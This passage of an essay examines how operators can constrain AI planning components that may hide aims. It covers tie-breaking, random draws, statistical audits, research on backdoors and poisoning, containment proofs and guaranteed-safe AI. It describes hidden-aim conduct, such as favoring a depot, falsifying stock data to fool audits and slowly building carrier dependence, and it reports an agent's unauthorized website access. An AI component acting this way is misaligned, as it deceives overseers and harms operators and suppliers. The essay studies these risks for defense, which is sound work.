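The simplest remedy is a smaller tolerance, but it removes only part of the slack. In the two-depot example, cutting the allowed gap from 1% to 0.1% rules out loads of 51 to 54 pallets at depot B, but loads of 40 to 50 remain possible because those plans are exactly tied. A tight tolerance also requires a tight bound. In the truck example, the solver obtained one only after splitting the problem into cases.

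The operator can narrow the choice further by stating a second objective. The solver first finds the lowest cost, then holds the cost at that level and optimizes the second objective. Suppose that objective is to make the busier depot's load as small as possible. With the cost fixed at 450, the only plan that does this has both depots ship 50 pallets. This is provably optimal because 100 pallets have to move, so the busier depot can't ship fewer than 50. Depot B gets the largest load possible at that cost, but it does so because of a rule the operator chose.

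If a larger model still has ties after the second step, the operator can add a third objective. The operator has to write these objectives, because a component that wrote them could again choose among the passing plans.

Sometimes the operator doesn't know what the second objective should be. Malaguti, Monaci and Paronuzzi (2026), in *Computing diverse solutions to optimization problems*, point out that people often discover further constraints and preferences only after seeing some plans. Their method computes a small pool of plans, all within a chosen percentage of the lowest cost, that differ in as many of the main yes-or-no decisions as possible. A planner might see four plans that serve the same stores from different depots, and notice that one depends on a single supplier. The pool helps people see how their options differ, but if an AI system then recommends one of the plans, it largely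 controls the choice.

### Drawing lots

When the operator has no reason to prefer one tied plan, they can choose at random. In the school example, Demeulemeester and colleagues give the plan without the twins a probability of 40% and each of the other three plans 20%, so every child has a 60% chance of a place. *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) likewise proposes drawing from a pool of solutions with stated probabilities instead of always using the same one.

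Working out ideal probabilities can take a lot of computing. Demeulemeester and colleagues also describe a cheaper method, which works as follows:

1. Put the parties in random order.
2. Among the best plans, keep those that are best for the first party.
3. Among these, keep the ones that are best for the second party, and continue down the list until one plan remains.

With two depots, B would come first on about half the days and ship 50 pallets. On the other days, A would come first, leaving B with 40. The step-by-step version of this method also works for near-optimal plans.

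Demeulemeester and colleagues tested the method on kidney exchange, in which a solver matches patients with other patients' donors. With 70 patient-donor pairs, finding one best plan took 0.03 seconds and using the random order took 0.05 seconds, not counting about a second to work out which patients the choice affected. Lotteries designed to be as fair as possible took between 1.7 and 14 seconds. The random order always gave the patient with the lowest chance of a transplant at least 40% of the chance that the best lottery could guarantee everyone.

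Shuffling the order of the variables before running the solver was a simple but poor substitute here. In almost all the largest cases, at least one patient's chance was below 5% of that best guarantee. Adding small random amounts to the objective did no better. Shuffling worked fairly well in a second test, on scheduling jobs for a machine, so an operator would have to test it on their own problem.

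The draw protects the operator only if no untrusted component can influence it. The random numbers should come from a source the operator controls. The operator should also draw from the original model's plans, because a rewritten model may already have dropped some of the tied plans, as RPX allows. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that some standard techniques for speeding up solvers also drop tied plans.

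### Checking the choices over a year

If the operator makes the draw and records it, checking is simple, because each day's plan should match that day's draw. An operator who leaves the choice to another component can still require that component to follow a declared rule, and can test the results statistically.

Suppose the rule for the two depots is that B's load should be a random whole number from 40 to 50, each equally likely. The mean is 45, and the variance is (11² − 1)/12 = 10. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a single day's load typically is from the mean, is √10, or 3.16. Over 250 working days, the average load has a standard error of

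3.16 / √250 = 0.2.

An actual average of 46 would be five standard errors too high, which would happen by chance in less than one year in a million. Any single day's plan looks normal, but an extra pallet a day is easy to see over a year.

Smaller biases are harder to detect. Suppose the operator investigates whenever the average is more than three standard errors too high (here, above 45.6). This rule would catch a bias of one pallet a day about 98% of the time and a bias of 0.6 pallets a day about half the time. It would usually miss a bias of 0.2 pallets a day, which amounts to 50 pallets a year. Detecting a bias half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many days.

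The calculation is valid only if each day's load is independent of the others. If the component draws one number a week and uses it for five days, 250 days contain only 50 separate draws. The standard error then rises to 0.45, and an average of 46 is only 2.2 standard errors too high. Luck alone would produce a deviation at least that large, in either direction, in about one year in 40.

The test also needs the declared rule, because without it there is no reason to expect an average of 45. A solver that always breaks ties the same way might send 50 pallets from depot B every day, just as Gurobi and CPLEX always leave out the twins. That average would be 25 standard errors above 45 even if nobody had favored B on purpose.

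In practice, demand and stock change from day to day, and so does the range of possible loads. The operator can calculate each day's range with the solver, work out the expected load and variance under the rule, and combine the days:

*z* = sum of (actual load − expected load) / √(sum of variances).

A value of 5 means the same as before. An operator who tests many carriers at once needs a strict limit, because with a limit of 2, about 23 out of 1,000 carriers would look favored each year by luck alone.

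Checking only the average can also miss a pattern. If depot B shipped 50 pallets on the half of the days when its rates were high and 40 on the rest, its average would still be 45. The standard deviation would reveal this, because it would be 5 instead of 3.16. But a component could match the expected standard deviation too and still give B its larger loads on the better-paid days, so the operator should also compare the loads with B's rates.

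The daily ranges have to come from data that the component cannot falsify. If it reported depot A's stock as 50 pallets instead of 60, the calculated range for depot B would shrink to the single value 50. B would get the maximum load every day, and the audit would show full compliance with the rule.

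## What output checks establish about a component with hidden aims

An operator who can't tell whether a trained component has a hidden aim can still try to make the aim harmless by checking what the component produces. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The component affects the world only through the plan.
2. A checker examines every plan before anyone acts on it.
3. The check covers everything the operator cares about.
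4. The component cannot influence the checker.

If all four premises are true, the component's aims don't matter, because the checker rejects every harmful plan. The reasoning is valid, so any weakness in the argument must be in its premises.

### Why inspecting the network is not enough

An operator could instead inspect the network for hidden behavior before installing it, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can fail. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a network that approves loans. The network is as accurate as one trained honestly, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it change an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it.

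The firm can add such a backdoor to any network. A bank that can only run the network has no practical way to find even one application on which its output differs from that of the version without the backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, the bank can't detect the backdoor even if it has all the weights and training data. The firm trains these networks as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

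Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The result for a bank with full access doesn't cover deep networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Their work shows that an inspection can miss a backdoor, but it doesn't establish how often real networks contain one.

Outsiders can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training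 text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. A planner would notice gibberish at once, and the experiment doesn't show that so few documents could plant a subtle preference for one depot. In a separate test, a backdoor that made the model switch to German weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

The most relevant later result, from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), favors defenders. The paper considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Their training run turns labeled examples into a network that recognizes triggers, so a defender with full access to the model and equally many labeled examples can repeat the procedure and recover the rule for what counts as a trigger. A rule too hard to learn from examples can't enter the network this way. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

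However, the defender first needs examples of the trigger, which may be available only after an incident. Kaneko's proof also doesn't help detect a backdoor, and it doesn't cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or directly in the weights.

Output checks avoid much of this difficulty because the checker doesn't need to know the trigger. Suppose a routing network behaves well for 300 days and then plans to ship 70 pallets from a depot that holds 60. The feasibility check rejects the plan that day, whatever caused it. Goldwasser and colleagues call for defenses that, like this check, work without detecting the backdoor. One of theirs adds random noise to the inputs, but unlike the pallet check, it requires the user to know roughly how large the attacker's changes could be.

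### Influence outside the plan

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove a guarantee that holds for any AI. They treated the AI as a source that may request any action at any time, then proved that the software around it carries out only permitted actions. They did this for PocketFlow, a small framework for running AI agents, and checked the proof with a program called Dafny.

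The guarantee depends on an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified software. This corresponds to the premise that the component acts only through the plan. A flaw in the operating system or hardware could make the assumption false, so they recommend isolating the agent by other means as well.

A forecaster that passes two numbers to a solver comes close to meeting this assumption. C.H. Robinson's agents do much more, including paying carriers, so an operator of such a system would have to check those actions too. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister described a failure outside logistics in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on an Australian government website without authorization, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Checking the agent's final answer could not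 have prevented this, because the agent had already acted.

A component can also influence people through what it writes. If it summarizes the solver's results, it can make one option sound risky without changing a number in the plan. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee. An operator can reduce this influence by accepting only numbers from the component and setting a fixed deadline for them, but planners then lose explanations they find useful.

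### From the checked plan to the trucks

A checker may approve a plan at six in the morning, but by ten a driver is ill and a store has canceled its order. If an AI agent then rearranges the loads, the earlier approval doesn't cover the new plan, so every revision needs the same check.

The operator also has to confirm that the warehouse carries out the approved plan. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection. For pallets, much of that inspection can be simple. Scanners at the gate can record what leaves, and a program can compare the records with the plan. Checking whether a sealed pallet contains the right goods takes more work.

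### Who controls the checker

Running the checker as a separate program doesn't make it independent if the component supplies the checker's data, writes its rules or can change its settings.

Moon and Varshney list what a user of their system still has to trust, including the written policy, the match between modeled actions and real effects, Dafny, and a short piece of connecting code. The list does not include the AI that chooses the actions. But language models also wrote the specification and the proof, and a careless or dishonest author could write a rule that every program satisfies, such as "the system ships what it ships". The proof would then be correct but worthless. To prevent this, their process limits the information available to the step that writes the specification, and further tests reject rules that don't distinguish good behavior from bad.

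A logistics operator can test the checker in a similar way by submitting plans that should fail, such as one that ships 70 pallets from depot A or one that skips a store. If the checker accepts either, its rules are incomplete or someone has changed them.

### Guaranteed-safe AI in a delivery network

The premise that the check covers everything that matters is the hardest to establish. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general way to approach it, with three parts:

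- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI, or its output, meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the AI. People don't need to follow the proof either, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

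Suppose a van has to deliver medicine within 160 minutes over a three-leg route. The world model specifies only that each leg takes between 30 and 50 minutes. The verifier can then prove that the van arrives within 150 minutes, whichever AI planned the route and whatever its aims.

Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. In the delivery example, a closed bridge could make one leg last two hours, and the proof would still be correct about a model that no longer matched the roads. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the same objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, arguing that a policy can pass the verifier and still be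 catastrophic if the world model is wrong.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model has to be sound but not exact. It doesn't need to predict the traffic as long as every real journey falls within its range. This also answers part of Dickson's concern about starting data. An operator who is unsure of a stock count of 60 can plan with "at least 55", and the proof holds if the true figure is 57.

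A wider range is more likely to contain the true value but supports weaker conclusions. If each leg could take up to 120 minutes, the van might need 360 minutes, and the verifier could no longer guarantee the delivery. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can also be informative. This objection seems too strong for pallets and vans, where useful ranges are often available, but fair for markets or human behavior.

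Ammann's best answer to the closed bridge is to monitor the system and keep a simple backup ready. Suppose a second van can deliver the medicine within 60 minutes of a call. If the first leg takes 70 minutes, the monitor detects that the model was wrong. Another leg could last until minute 120, which would be too late to call the backup, so the operator calls it at once and the medicine arrives by minute 130. The AI's route doesn't have to be safe all the way to the end, as long as the backup can still take over after the next step.

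The backup's 60 minutes is also an assumption about the world, so Dickson's objection still applies on a smaller scale. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that this always happens, since any formal description of the world is another model. Adding detail can bring a model closer to reality, but no one can certify that the two match without first setting explicit limits on the world being modeled. A warehouse with fixed aisles comes closer to meeting that condition than a road network does.

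Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them visible. They also give a formula for how model error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of *n* steps, a verified policy meets its specification throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error each day, the guaranteed minimum probability over 250 working days is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%.

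The 0.1% has to be estimated from past experience, which is less reliable when a component has a hidden aim. The component's choices partly determine which roads and suppliers the company uses, so the model could be wrong more often under the component's plans than it was before.

The two sides are closer on delivery networks than on AI in general. Martinez Suñe, who works on ARIA's programme, points out in a comment on Dickson's essay that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Dickson accepts that guarantees may be possible for rough approximations over short periods, and a daily delivery plan covers a short period. His hardest cases are harmful DNA and misinformation, which are much harder to model than trucks.

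Critics and defenders of formal verification still disagree about harms that nobody has put in the model. One commenter in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof of harmlessness would have to list every way the rest of the world could suffer. A delivery plan might, for example, bankrupt a small supplier or send vans past a school at closing time. In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro, a coauthor of the guaranteed-safe proposal, defends a narrower use, in which an untrusted AI supplies a plan with a proof that it meets stated goals, and a trusted system checks the proof with little computation. This check is sound for the stated goals but doesn't protect against harms those goals leave out.

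### Where ARIA's programme stands

Dalrymple launched a programme based on these ideas, and ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann explains that the programme was originally also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

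The programme has also changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialized ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for that work into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then made cybersecurity the first application, with eight projects sharing £22 million, and dropped a planned funding call for physical systems.

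Existing projects on physical systems continue, including SAILS, which has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Ammann lists inventory management and fleet planning among possible later uses, but the programme ends in 2027. For now, the strongest evidence about certificates in logistics comes from optimization research.

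Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, supports verified software but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verification can't replace work on AI safety itself. A delivery company can check every plan and also prefer a supplier that tests its models for hidden behavior.

### Which hidden aims a check can reach

How much protection a check gives depends on what the component is trying to do:

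| Hidden aim | What a check on each plan can do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Break a written rule | reject the plan | harm that no rule covers |
| Waste money | limit the waste, if there is a bound | waste within the accepted gap |
| Favor one party | limit the favor to plans that pass | a steady preference among those plans |
| Build up stocks or dependence | little, unless a rule covers the total | slow growth over months |
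| Withhold service | reject a plan that skips a required delivery | sending no plan at all |

Checks work best against rule-breaking, because the evidence is in the plan. They also work well against waste when the operator can bound it. In the two-depot example, a 1% gap allows at most 4.50 of waste a day, or 1,125 over 250 working days. Favoritism may add no cost, so the operator needs audits over time to find it.

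Slow accumulation is harder to catch because each day's plan can be acceptable. If a component orders two unneeded pallets a day for a warehouse, it adds 500 pallets in 250 days. The same checker can prevent this by enforcing a limit on total stock, but a limit on each order won't be enough. The operator has to think of limiting the total in advance, and someone has to count the stock.

Dependence on one carrier is difficult to measure. Suppose a component gives one carrier slightly more work each month, until its competitors stop serving the region. The next model correctly includes only that carrier, and a certificate correctly proves that no cheaper plan exists. The certificate compares the plan only with alternatives that are still available, so it can't show that earlier plans helped to eliminate the others. An operator can track each carrier's share of the work and set a minimum for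 a second carrier, accepting a higher cost today to keep an alternative available.

A checker can reject a bad plan but can't produce a good one, so if the component stops responding, the operator needs another way to plan, such as a solver running on last week's demand. The operator could run one day a month without the component to find out whether the backup works and how much it costs. A plan can also pass every check and still leave the same store short each time goods are scarce, because many models allow unmet demand at a penalty. Adding a limit on each store's shortages over a month would let the checker detect this.

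### When people stop looking

A certificate can make an operator less safe if people believe it covers more than it does. Ammann's guarantees are conditional, so monitoring is still useful for checking whether the conditions hold. But the critic who called the approximations risible also said that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee, and a busy planner might well reason the same way.

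Experiments on automated advice suggest this concern is realistic. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid monitored better. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to report, and some followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Complacency appeared when people had to divide their attention among several tasks, as dispatchers usually do.

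These studies tested aids that sometimes gave wrong advice. A valid certificate is correct about its claim, so a planner can safely rely on it for that claim. The missed events are a closer parallel, because a planner who sees a proved gap of zero may not check whether depot B really charges 3.9 per pallet.

Displaying the conditions with the result would help more with this problem than removing the certificate, because without a certificate a planner can trust the word "optimal" on a screen just as easily and with less reason. The display could read: "No cheaper plan exists if depot B charges 3.9 for store 1 and depot A holds 60 pallets." The planner then knows which two figures to look up. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in such assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs, and the programme is funding tools that help people examine them. An operator can also occasionally put a wrong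 freight rate into a practice plan and count how many planners question it.
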